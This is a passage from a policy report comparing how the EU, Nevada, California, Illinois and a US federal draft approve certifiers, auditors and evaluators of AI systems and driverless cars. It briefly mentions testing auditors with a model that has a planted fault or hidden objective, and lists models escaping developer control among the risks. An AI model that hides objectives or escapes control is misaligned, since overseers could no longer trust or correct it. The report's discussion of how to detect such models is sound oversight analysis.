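A notified body may have to examine a product, audit the company behind it, or both. EU product laws draw on a common set of procedures, called modules. Jacobs and colleagues worked out which modules apply to which AI products, and which accreditation standard suits certifiers that carry out each one. For the standards, they relied on European Accreditation's published preferences, which are not legally binding.

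| Procedure | What the certifier examines | Preferred accreditation standard |
|---|---|---|
| Annex VII of the AI Act | The provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation | ISO/IEC 17065, for product certifiers |
| Module B, type examination | The design of the product | Usually ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Module H, full quality assurance | The manufacturer's quality system | In several cases ISO/IEC 17021-1, for management system certifiers, with added product knowledge |

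A manufacturer of radio equipment that uses AI as a safety component needs a certifier that can judge the equipment if it chooses type examination, or one that can audit a company if it chooses full quality assurance. Jacobs and colleagues consider the accreditation standards well suited to these tasks. They object mainly to the procedures, because type examination can leave out the company's quality system even though an AI system may keep learning after its release or behave in ways that a single inspection could not predict. They think a certifier also needs to know how the company monitors its AI system and responds when the system changes.

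The Commission's first Omnibus proposal would have added an audit of the quality system for AI in regulated products and removed the AI Act's own technical checks for those products. Jacobs and colleagues warned that, under Module H, a certifier could then approve the company without assessing the AI system. The final law requires both the audit and the technical checks. A notified body for these products will therefore need auditors and people who can examine an AI system, whichever module the manufacturer chooses.

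For its technical checks under Annex VII, a notified body may get full access to the training and test data where this is relevant, and it may tell the provider to run more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. This is far more than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has to do, but the Act does not require a body applying for notification to show that it can find a known fault in a test system before it takes on this work.

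### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus postponed the requirements for the systems that notified bodies will assess. The requirements for biometric systems and the other listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The rules on designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, so certifiers can apply well before most providers need them.

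A certifier that wants approval under both the AI Act and a product law can now apply once and be assessed once, if the product law allows it. Notified bodies already designated under a product law may also temporarily assess AI in those products without a separate AI designation, if their existing designation covered paragraphs 4, 5, 10 and 11 of Article 31. These paragraphs deal with independence, integrity and competence. They don't cover insurance, but product laws generally require it.

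An older designation seems less likely to satisfy paragraph 11, which requires staff who know the relevant types of AI. Applying the condition strictly might exclude many certifiers, but a loose reading would let experts on lifts or toys assess AI based on their earlier approval. The timing is also odd, because the certifiers' temporary power would end about six months before the requirements for AI in these products apply. The law's preamble describes that power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, and certifiers that use the shortcut must apply for a full designation by 28 January 2028. The power could still help providers that want an early assessment.

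Applicants must now describe their scope using codes from a list of 22. Eleven refer to product laws, three to kinds of biometric system and eight to AI technologies. A certifier of systems that recognise emotions in video, for instance, would need the codes for emotion recognition and for image and video processing. This should stop a certifier from using approval for one kind of AI to assess a very different kind. The codes are still coarse, since one covers all generative AI, from chatbots to video generators.

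The Omnibus also stopped some providers from choosing their own notified body. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI, is now responsible for assessing certain high-risk systems that require third-party assessment. These include systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with several exceptions such as AI in regulated products. The Commission must entrust the assessments to notified bodies and can immediately remove a body from this work if it performs poorly. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the body has less reason to please a provider that did not choose it.

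### Designations by late 2026

The number of certifiers that member states had designated under the AI Act by late 2026 is not readily available, but it is probably small. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most member states were behind schedule a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming national authorities. In Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*, notified bodies complain about the same problem, since a certifier cannot apply to an authority that does not yet exist. The Omnibus cites delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

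A shortage could also lower standards. If only a few certifiers are available in 2027, authorities may hesitate to reject a weak applicant or suspend a weak notified body, because providers would have no one else to certify their systems.

### Evaluators of the most advanced models

The most advanced AI models do not need a notified body. The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini, by their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). A notified body might assess a biometric product built on such a model, but the Commission supervises the model itself. The Commission gained powers to enforce the rules for these models on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

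The main criteria for outside evaluators appear in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. The evaluators must be "adequately qualified", which means that they:

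- have significant expertise in the risk in question, and skill and experience in evaluating models
- have appropriate information security
- have agreed to protect any commercial secrets they need to see

The first condition screens for competence, and it is closer to the task than Article 31 because it requires experience in evaluating models. The other two protect the developer's information. The code separately requires the evaluators to be independent, but none of the three conditions mentions financial ties or requires insurance or accreditation.

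No authority approves the evaluators in advance. The developer chooses them and must justify its choice to the AI Office by reference to these conditions. The proof that an evaluator meets them is therefore a document written by its client, whereas a notified body must convince a public authority before it can work for anyone.

A developer may also do without external evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model on the risk in question, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it does not have to delay the model until an evaluator becomes available.

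## What Nevada requires of autonomous vehicle certifiers

Nevada created a licence for certifiers of driverless cars in March 2012. The rules fill ten short sections of the Nevada Administrative Code (482A.200 to 482A.290). An applicant must post a $500,000 bond or deposit the same sum in cash, but it may need only a signed statement to show its expertise.

Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses "autonomous vehicle certification facilities", which can then issue certificates confirming that a vehicle or its driving system meets the state's legal requirements. Manufacturers can certify their own vehicles without a licence, and there seems to be no public record of any facility obtaining one.

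### What a certifier has to judge

Chapter 482A of the Nevada Revised Statutes, which has the same number as the regulation, sets the requirements for vehicles. A vehicle that depends on a human driver needs a switch for the automated system, an indicator that shows when the system is driving, and an alert for the driver to take over if the system fails. A fully autonomous vehicle must instead be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a failure, meaning a reasonably safe state such as a complete stop. Vehicles that operate with a human on board must also be able to obey traffic laws.

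A mechanic could confirm that a car has the switch. It takes far more skill to judge whether a car will stop safely when its software fails on a busy road, and the regulation prescribes no test for this. The "necessary knowledge and expertise" that an applicant claims could therefore mean very different levels of skill.

### What an applicant has to prove

| Criterion | Property it bears on | Level of proof | When the DMV checks |
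|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and expertise to certify vehicles | Competence | Declared | At every application |
| Demonstration of how the facility will certify vehicles | Competence | Observed at work | Only if the DMV asks |
| $500,000 bond or cash deposit | Solvency | Documented | At every application |
| Financial statements and bank records | Solvency | Documented | Only if the DMV asks |
| No unpaid court judgments from the certification business | Solvency | Not specified | Not specified |
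| No convictions for fraud or dishonesty | Honesty | Not specified | Not specified |
| No forged vehicle titles or evasion of vehicle taxes | Honesty | Not specified | Not specified |
| No misrepresentation of important facts | Honesty | Not specified | Not specified |
| Main place of business in Nevada, with records open to inspection | None directly, but it makes later checks easier | Documented | Location at application, records only if the DMV asks |
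| Compliance with any child support order | None | Declared | At every application |

A licence lasts one year, and renewal follows the same process as the first application. The DMV is certain to check the bond because applicants must submit it, or cash, with the application. It may inspect the facility and ask for a demonstration, but it can also grant the licence without doing either, relying on the applicant's declaration. Even a demonstration would be weaker evidence than the audits ANAB witnesses, because a new facility has no clients yet and can choose what to show.

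Knowingly falsifying a licence application is a gross misdemeanour, and the DMV can impose a fine of up to $2,500 for breaking the rules. These penalties may discourage applicants who know they lack the skills, but not those who overestimate their ability, which seems a likely problem in a new field.

The regulation also lets the DMV examine an applicant's finances, but it sets no minimum for reserves or income. The DMV may use this information only to decide whether the applicant is suitable.

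### What the bond would pay for

The bond is $500,000 per application, however many vehicles the facility certifies. A company that tests even one vehicle on Nevada's roads needs ten times as much, $5 million, in insurance, a bond or cash.

The Nevada DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Registry Application* (2024) includes a bond form that is mainly for testing companies but has a box for certification facilities. The form allows anyone injured by the bondholder's fraud, or by its violation of Nevada's autonomous vehicle rules, to sue the surety, the company that guarantees the bond. A certifier that makes an honest mistake may have committed neither, so the person injured might get nothing from the bond. The surety can cancel the bond with 30 days' notice.

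This form lists $5 million for both testing companies and certifiers, although the regulation requires only $500,000 from certifiers. The DMV probably added the certifiers' box to a form it had designed for testing companies. The risk of losing either sum may or may not make a certifier more careful.

### Rules borrowed from scrapyards

Nevada screens for honesty mainly by looking for past dishonesty. The DMV can refuse an applicant that has cheated the state of taxes or fees on a vehicle sale, forged an owner's signature on a vehicle title, or forged a signature to obtain the rights to an abandoned vehicle. The last of these grounds would rarely apply to a software testing company.

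The list appears to come from the rules for businesses that repair and scrap cars. The Nevada DMV's *Proposed Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2011), an early draft, put the certifier's licence in chapter 487 of the administrative code. Chapter 487 of the Nevada Revised Statutes governs the repair, removal and disposal of vehicles. In that chapter, *NRS 487.165* (2017) lists evidence that an applicant is unfit, and its clause on vehicle taxes and fees is almost identical to the one for certifiers. According to FindLaw, that section applies to automobile wreckers, salvage pools, garages and body shops.

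Nevada left out some of the stricter parts when it adapted these rules. For wreckers, evidence of unfitness includes having helped manage a wrecking business whose licence the state revoked for cause. The certifier's list has no such clause, although the DMV may refuse to consider a new application from someone who has broken the autonomous vehicle rules. Body shops pay the same $300 fee as certifiers, but under section 487.630 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, a new applicant must also supply fingerprints for an FBI check. The certifier regulation doesn't require fingerprints, so it is unclear how the DMV would discover a conviction that an applicant didn't mention.

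A record of fraud is a good reason to refuse a certifier, but most applicants, including some who would hide a fault to keep a client, will have no such record.

Evidence of unfitness includes misrepresenting an important fact, intentionally or through gross negligence. This could apply to a certifier's reports as well as its past, so a facility that issued a false certificate might lose its licence. But the DMV doesn't test vehicles, and it would probably learn about a false certificate only from a crash or a complaint. The facility must keep records of the make, model, year and identification number of every vehicle it certifies, but the regulation does not explicitly require it to keep test results, which an inspector would need to understand why a vehicle passed.

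### Ties to manufacturers

None of the ten sections bars a certifier from having a stake in a manufacturer, or a manufacturer from owning a certifier. They also do not restrict consulting for clients or require an applicant to disclose such ties. The DMV might notice these ties if it examined the applicant's finances, but the regulation does not list them as grounds for refusal. The public would be unlikely to find them in the licensing file, because the DMV must keep the file confidential unless the applicant consents or a court orders its release.

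Nevada lets a manufacturer use its own subsidiary as a certifier, which is a large gap compared with the EU's rules for notified bodies. Closing that gap would make little difference, because the manufacturer could sign the certificate itself. Ownership would matter more to a buyer who saw a licensed facility's certificate and assumed it came from an independent company.

### How the proof of expertise disappeared

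Nevada's legislature passed its first law on autonomous vehicles in 2011 and told the DMV to set minimum safety standards. In a statement attached to its *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012), the DMV wrote that it "does not have the expertise to create the technical safety testing standards" that the industry was used to. It described its regulation as a set of administrative rules.

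Both the 2011 draft and the final regulation nevertheless required applicants to prove that they had the necessary knowledge and expertise, pay the $300 fee, and post the $500,000 bond. The final version let the DMV decide what proof to require, much as the AI Act leaves this to notifying authorities. The DMV also expected its enforcement staff to inspect certification facilities and audit them at random.

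The 2012 rules were stricter for testing companies too. A company had to demonstrate the technology to the DMV and prove that its vehicles had driven at least 10,000 miles in autonomous mode. It also needed a bond of $1 million for up to five vehicles, $2 million for six to ten, or $3 million for a larger fleet.

*Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) revised the statute. The DMV may still license certification facilities, but its rules on testing and operating autonomous vehicles may no longer add requirements to those in the statute. In August 2018 the DMV amended its regulation and replaced the certifier's proof of expertise with the present declaration. The rules for companies that test autonomous vehicles also no longer mention the 10,000 miles or the demonstration.

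It is unclear why Nevada changed the certifier's licence. The 2017 limit applies to requirements for vehicles, so the DMV could probably have kept asking certifiers for proof. It may have decided that it could not judge that proof. Nevada now asks for less technical evidence than it did in 2012, while the certifier's bond is unchanged and testing companies need more financial backing.

### Manufacturers certify their own vehicles

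Before an autonomous vehicle can operate on Nevada's roads, the DMV requires a certificate from the manufacturer, the developer of the driving system or a licensed facility. For testing, the application requires certification by the manufacturer or developer. The 2012 regulation already let manufacturers supply their own certificates, as the 2011 draft had proposed. The current rules extend this option to companies that develop the driving system but do not build the car.

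In the testing application, a company representative initials statements such as that each vehicle can obey the traffic laws and that a fully autonomous one can reach a minimal risk condition. The representative then signs under penalty of perjury. The DMV also requires proof of insurance, but its list of required documents does not include test results.

Nevada requires less in some respects for regular operation than for testing. The Nevada DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a February briefing for state legislators, explains that a manufacturer or developer certifies each make, model and year of vehicle. Certification is free, and the $5 million requirement and special crash reports for test vehicles do not apply. Owners still need ordinary vehicle insurance. Requiring less financial backing after testing makes sense if testing is the most dangerous stage, but a commercial fleet may be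 much larger than a test fleet.

After reviewing the paperwork, the DMV issues a document that it also calls a "Certificate of Compliance". The Nevada DMV's *Register a Vehicle* states that the department does not test or certify vehicles, although the certificate's title might suggest that the state had examined the car.

### Whether Nevada ever licensed a facility

The 2026 briefing describes self-certification for testing and for operation but does not mention certification facilities. In 2012 the DMV planned to set up the facility programme after finishing the testing rules, because the public could not yet buy autonomous vehicles. Licensing files are confidential, so the lack of a public record does not prove that no facility was ever licensed. However, a licensed facility would have to display its licence to the public and print the number on its invoices, so an active one would probably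 have left some trace.

An obvious reason nobody would apply is that a manufacturer can certify its own vehicles for free, so it has little reason to pay a facility. The regulation also allows a facility to certify used vehicles for anyone who asks. That might have attracted owners who had converted ordinary cars, but the developer of the driving system can certify those too.

Nevada has no known licensees, so there is no evidence from the state on whether its criteria identify reliable certifiers. A state working group on autonomous vehicle safety first met in January 2026 and hopes to clarify the responsibilities of agencies and manufacturers.

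### Whom California believes

California also relies heavily on manufacturers but requires them to get a permit from its DMV. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) distinguishes a permit for testing with a driver in the vehicle from a permit for testing without one. According to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018), a company that wanted the driverless permit had to certify that its vehicle could operate without a driver. It also had to certify that the vehicle met federal safety standards, or show that it had an exemption.

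California required more supporting material than Nevada does now. The company had to explain how it would monitor its vehicles, submit a plan for dealing with the police, and train its remote operators. The California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* shows that the state, like Nevada, also required $5 million in financial backing. But California still relied on the manufacturer's statement that the car could drive itself. It has since issued further rules, most recently in 2026.

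Both states build on federal practice. American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and attach a label to confirm it. Nevada will not register an autonomous vehicle without that label.

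## What California, Illinois and other states require of AI auditors

In 2026 California and Illinois passed three laws on outside audits of AI. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state, and its SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for a more select group, the independent verification organisations (IVOs). Neither California law requires developers to have an audit. Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest AI developers to hire an auditor of their choice every year.

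AB 1405 and SB 315 both require auditors to be competent, but neither makes them prove it to a public authority before they start work. SB 813 may be stricter, depending on the criteria the agency must write by January 2028. None of the three laws requires a bond or insurance, so Nevada's licence for certifiers of driverless cars sets a stricter test of solvency.

### California's register of auditors

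AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the text published by the Californian news organisation CalMatters (*AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so it resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 audit more than a test of a model. Someone who only tests models for dangerous behaviour probably does not have to register.

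An auditor that registers must give the agency:

- its name and contact details
- a list of the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services, in 500 words or fewer
- a standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods

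The auditor also pays an annual fee, which may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The agency publishes the information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state. But auditors must show their registration number in advertisements for covered audits, and some buyers may mistake it for a mark of quality.

The operating procedure is the most useful item for judging competence. An auditor that claims its method detects 95% of some kind of fault must explain where that figure comes from. This requirement doesn't apply to auditors that make no such claim, and any auditor may redact trade secrets. AB 1405 also lists no grounds for refusing an applicant, so an auditor with no accreditation and a poor procedure can apparently register if it completes the form and pays the fee.

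### The duties of a registered auditor

AB 1405's independence rules apply to each audit and are not checked at registration. An auditor may not take on a client if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It may not evaluate its own work, such as a control it designed for the client. Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, and the auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the client in the matter under audit.

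The rule on an auditor's own work has no time limit, so it is stricter on this point than ISO's two-year wait. The rule on jobs is weak. An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version lets them start negotiating for a job the day after they finish, so an auditor who hopes to work at an AI company still has a reason to please it. The law also does not treat a reasonable fee as a forbidden interest in itself, or limit the share of income an auditor may earn from one client.

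AB 1405 requires an auditor to make sure that its team collectively has the knowledge and skills for the audit, including any specialised expertise. The auditor decides for itself whether its team meets this requirement. Unlike ISO/IEC 42006, AB 1405 sets no minimum education, experience or training. The agency may adopt further standards on competence and independence, so it could add a test of competence later.

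| Requirement | Property it bears on | Level of proof | Who receives the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifications and accreditations, if any | Competence | Declared | Agency and public |
| Standard operating procedure | Competence | Documented | Agency and public, except for trade secrets |
| Recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | Competence | Declared | Client |
| Team with the necessary skills | Competence | Declared | Client |
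| No tie likely to impair independence | Independence | Declared | Client |
| No audit of the auditor's own work | Independence | Declared | Client |
| No job talks with the client during the audit | Independence | Declared | Client |
| No team member who recently had a significant role in the matter at the client | Independence | Declared | Client |
| Impartial judgement in planning and reporting | Honesty | Declared | Client |

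The last column follows from how the auditor confirms that it obeyed the rules. The auditor signs a statement in the audit report, and AB 1405 requires it to give that report only to the client. The report must explain the basis for its results and disclose any important gaps in the evidence or in the auditor's access. These are good requirements, but a client that received an undeserved pass is unlikely to complain that the auditor broke them.

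### Complaints and removal

The agency will run an online form where anyone can report misconduct, and it may investigate those reports. Outsiders will often lack the evidence to complain, since they may never see the audit report, but an employee of the auditor might know that the team found a fault and left it out. Under AB 1405, auditors may not prevent employees from reporting violations or punish them for doing so. Auditors must also keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, so an investigator could compare what the team found with what it reported. These provisions are more likely to expose a hidden fault than anything an auditor submits when it registers.

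The agency may remove an auditor from the register for any violation of AB 1405 and refer the auditor to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. It must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem or contest the removal. Removal would be a serious penalty, because the auditor could no longer sell covered audits. AB 1405 sets no fine of its own and does not say how long a removed auditor must wait before registering again.

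### The exemption for accountants

Licensed accountants and accounting firms have to register too, but they can follow their own profession's rules instead of AB 1405's rules on independence, competence and the contents of reports. To qualify, they must comply with three sets of rules:

- the California Accountancy Act
- the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants
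- the institute's attestation standards, which govern reports on matters other than a company's accounts

Their reports must still address the subjects that AB 1405 requires.

Exempt accountants are still bound by their profession's code, which covers integrity, independence and competence, but the exemption changes who enforces these duties. If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has violated AB 1405, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The board licenses accountants, and that licence mainly documents competence in accounting. The board should be able to recognise a forbidden shareholding, but it is less clear that it could tell whether an auditor had misunderstood a model's safety controls.

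### What SB 813 fixes for independent verification organisations

SB 813 became law on the same day as AB 1405. An IVO is an auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated as having "demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Designation is optional for auditors, and developers don't have to hire an IVO.

The agency must publish its criteria and application requirements by January 2028. The law lists four criteria that the agency must consider "at a minimum", so the agency can add others.

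| Criterion | Property it bears on | What the law fixes | What the agency decides | Level of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to assess AI risks and identify suitable metrics and methods | Competence | Applicants submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use | Whether these are good enough | Documented, or higher if the agency wishes |
| Staff with sufficient technical expertise | Competence | Applicants submit their qualifications | What counts as sufficient | Documented, or higher if the agency wishes |
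| Management of conflicts of interest | Independence | Clients may pay market rates, but payment may not depend on the result | Which other ties are acceptable | Documented |
| Independence from the client | Independence | No operational or management dependence, and no control by the client over conclusions | What evidence to demand | Documented |

Applicants must also supply whatever documents the agency needs to verify the application. The law allows the agency to judge applicants on these documents alone. It also allows the agency to give them a model with a planted fault, similar to the one in Anthropic's 2025 experiment with a hidden objective, and designate only those that find the fault. The law does not mention insurance or reserves, set a length for each designation, or provide for anyone to repeat an IVO's work.

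Some of the instructions to the agency suggest a conventional scheme. Where practicable, it must align its criteria with existing audit and assurance standards, such as ISO's, which rely mostly on documents and on watching auditors at work. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know a lot about what competent evaluation involves, but they work for companies that IVOs may later assess.

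The law gives more attention to honesty when it turns to losing a designation. The agency's procedures for suspending or ending one must take account of:

- important misrepresentations in an application, a required disclosure or an audit report
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- failure to follow appropriate standards or keep adequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
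- lapses in cybersecurity

An IVO could thus lose its status over a false audit report if someone discovers that it is false. Each IVO has to report annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods, and on changes in governance or funding that affect its independence, but it does not have to report how often its verdicts proved wrong.

Earlier drafts required more of the assessment. One defined a covered audit as a check on whether an AI system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final version instead defines it as a check of internal controls and processes, as AB 1405 does. A July 2026 committee analysis for the California State Assembly describes another abandoned idea, an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceed the legal minimum and achieve demonstrable outcomes.

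### How certified developers lost their protection from lawsuits

Legislators turned SB 813, introduced in February 2025 on an unrelated subject, into a plan for the Attorney General to designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations", which would certify AI models and applications. Each designation would last three years and be renewable. Applicants would submit a plan for dealing with risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control.

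This version gave developers a strong reason to seek certification. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could defeat the lawsuit by proving that the model had a certificate at the time (an affirmative defence). A later draft weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would have assumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

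Legislators removed the presumption when they rewrote the bill again. They also renamed the certifiers IVOs and moved the scheme from the Attorney General to a new state commission. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7 on 27 January 2026, and by then its title referred to the commission and IVOs (FastDemocracy, *SB 813*, 2026). The Assembly later replaced the commission with the Government Operations Agency.

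The official summaries of the bill do not explain why legislators removed the protection. The change reduced the harm a bad certifier could do. With an affirmative defence, one mistaken or dishonest certificate could have left injured people with no claim against the developer, so the criteria for choosing certifiers would have mattered a great deal. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified by the agency is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. But developers also have less reason to pay for a voluntary assessment.

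### Illinois lets developers choose their auditors

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires "large frontier developers" to undergo annual independent audits. These developers have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), calls SB 315 the first state law to require such audits.

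From January 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. It must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied. The state will keep a list of developers but will not license, register or approve auditors.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". Levi and colleagues say this includes technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The Act's wording is looser, requiring experience of "employing or contracting with" people who have that expertise. An audit firm that once hired a suitable specialist might therefore qualify even if that person had left. The audit report must list everyone involved, so a reader could look for a specialist among the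 names.

| Requirement | Property it bears on | Level of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety | Competence | Whatever the developer accepts, probably documents |
| Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices | Competence | Documented, through the methodology in the report |
| No financial interest between auditor and developer, in either direction | Independence | Not specified |
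| No payment that depends on the result | Independence | Not specified |
| Disclosure of staff conflicts and of how the auditor manages them | Independence | Declared in the report |
| Lead auditor's signature certifying the results | Honesty | Declared in the report |

The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares in the developer would clearly count, but a large consultancy contract might not. The auditor can also use staff who recently worked for the developer. It must disclose any such conflict in its report, but can still do the audit. As in California, the developer pays the auditor and can replace it the following year.

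### Who judges an Illinois auditor, and when

The developer is the first to judge the auditor, when it hires one. The EU's code of practice requires a developer to justify its choice of evaluators to the AI Office, but Illinois requires no justification and gives no official the power to veto an auditor.

State officials first see the auditor's methods, staff and declared conflicts after the audit, in a report that the developer may redact only for permitted reasons. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The Act does not expressly let officials order a second audit.

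A court could make the final decision on whether an auditor is qualified. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to have an independent audit "as required", and might argue that an audit by an unqualified firm does not count. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The developer would pay the penalty, because the Act sets none for auditors, even for one that signed a false report. The Act also gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

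The developer is a poor first judge of the auditor's honesty because it benefits from a lenient report. It may be a better judge of competence, since it employs people who understand frontier models. A developer that wants to discover its own weaknesses could use that knowledge to choose a competent auditor, but the law gives it only a modest incentive to do so.

### What the Illinois auditor examines

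The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and assesses its internal controls. Much of this work is checking that the developer followed its own framework, and ordinary auditing skills help a lot with that. The audit also covers the Act's ban on developers making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which can be harder to check. To check a claim that a model cannot help make a biological weapon, for example, an auditor would need to understand the tests behind the claim and might want to repeat them.

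The Act gives the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions protect secrets but could make a technical review slower and less thorough.

Illinois sets no criteria for the people who test the models. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also disclose how much these evaluators were involved. But it can choose evaluators that would not meet the Act's criteria for auditors, including a firm in which it owns shares.

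### Virginia, Connecticut and Ohio

Other states have moved more cautiously on IVOs. Virginia opted for a feasibility study. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 797* (2026), the governor approved the state's bill on IVOs on 8 April 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July. Connecticut's version is a pilot, and Ohio's proposal is House Bill 628. A pilot could be especially useful if officials tracked the systems that IVOs had assessed, since the results would show which kinds of IVO had assessed them correctly.

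### The federal proposal

The most demanding criteria are in *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft dated 2 June. The draft would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would check compliance with the law and, unlike the Illinois auditor, would also have to judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate.

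The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would issue the licences. Its director would have to make two main findings about each applicant:

- The applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. This is broader than independence from one client, and IVOs would also have to disclose their sources of funding and audit the ties of their own staff and leaders.
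- Every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The plan covers its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and how it will keep them up to date.

An applicant could prove both findings with documents, although the director could consult expert panels on particular risks. The second finding is hard for a plan to satisfy, and a director who applied it literally might license nobody, because an independent verification organization (IVO) can detect a weakness but cannot force a developer to correct it.

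The draft is stronger on what happens after licensing. The director could order a back-check, a further audit to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which neither California nor Illinois provides for. The draft does not require a different IVO to do the repeat audit, though, and an IVO checking its own findings would be a much weaker test. The director would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short on risk mitigation, regardless of its staff's qualifications or its procedures.

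The draft requires no bond. It would protect licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed, so a careless IVO could lose its licence but would not owe damages for that harm. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which a plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

| Criterion in the federal draft | Property it bears on | Level of proof |
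|---|---|---|
| Independence from the AI industry | Independence | Documented |
| Adequate plan for assessing models | Competence | Documented |
| Signed certificate that the report is accurate and complete | Honesty | Declared |
| Signed certificate that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts | Competence and independence | Declared |
| Findings that hold up in a repeat audit, if the director orders one | Competence and honesty | Compared with a second result |
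| Verified models that prove to have acceptable risk mitigation | Competence and honesty | Compared with a later result |

Part of this draft has since become a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill would require large frontier developers to have an annual independent compliance audit (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Only "very large" developers would also need continuing assessments by licensed IVOs, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

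BillTrack50 adds that the bill would override state laws that impose new audit-related duties on AI developers. If Congress passed it in that form, it could displace Illinois's audit requirement. California's register might survive, since its duties fall on auditors. Illinois's Act already lets developers comply by following a federal law that the state has designated, but only if that law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the Act's own.

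## The schemes side by side, and four views of what they should screen for

The table compares six schemes for approving certifiers. Brackets give the level of proof, and "not specified" means the rule does not set a method of checking. Rules on independence appear under honesty because most schemes use independence as a stand-in for honesty.

| Scheme | Honesty | Competence | Solvency |
|---|---|---|---|
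| ISO/IEC 42006, with ISO/IEC 17021-1 | No conflicts of interest, no consultancy for clients (declared, then documented) | University-level education, four years' work experience, 24 hours' training (documented); ability to conduct an audit (observed at work) | Insurance or similar cover in proportion to clients' revenue (documented) |
| EU notified bodies | "Highest degree of professional integrity" (declared); independence from the provider and its competitors (declared, then documented) | Enough staff who know the relevant AI (documented, or observed at work if accredited) | "Appropriate" liability insurance, unless the state bears the liability (documented) |
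| Nevada | No fraud or dishonesty (not specified) | Knowledge and expertise (declared); a demonstration if the DMV asks (observed at work) | $500,000 bond or cash deposit (documented) |
| California's registry | No tie likely to impair independence, impartial judgement (declared, to the client) | Team with the necessary skills (declared, to the client); operating procedure (documented) | None |
| California's IVOs | Independence from the client, management of conflicts (documented) | Technical staff and suitable methods (documented, or higher if the agency wishes) | None |
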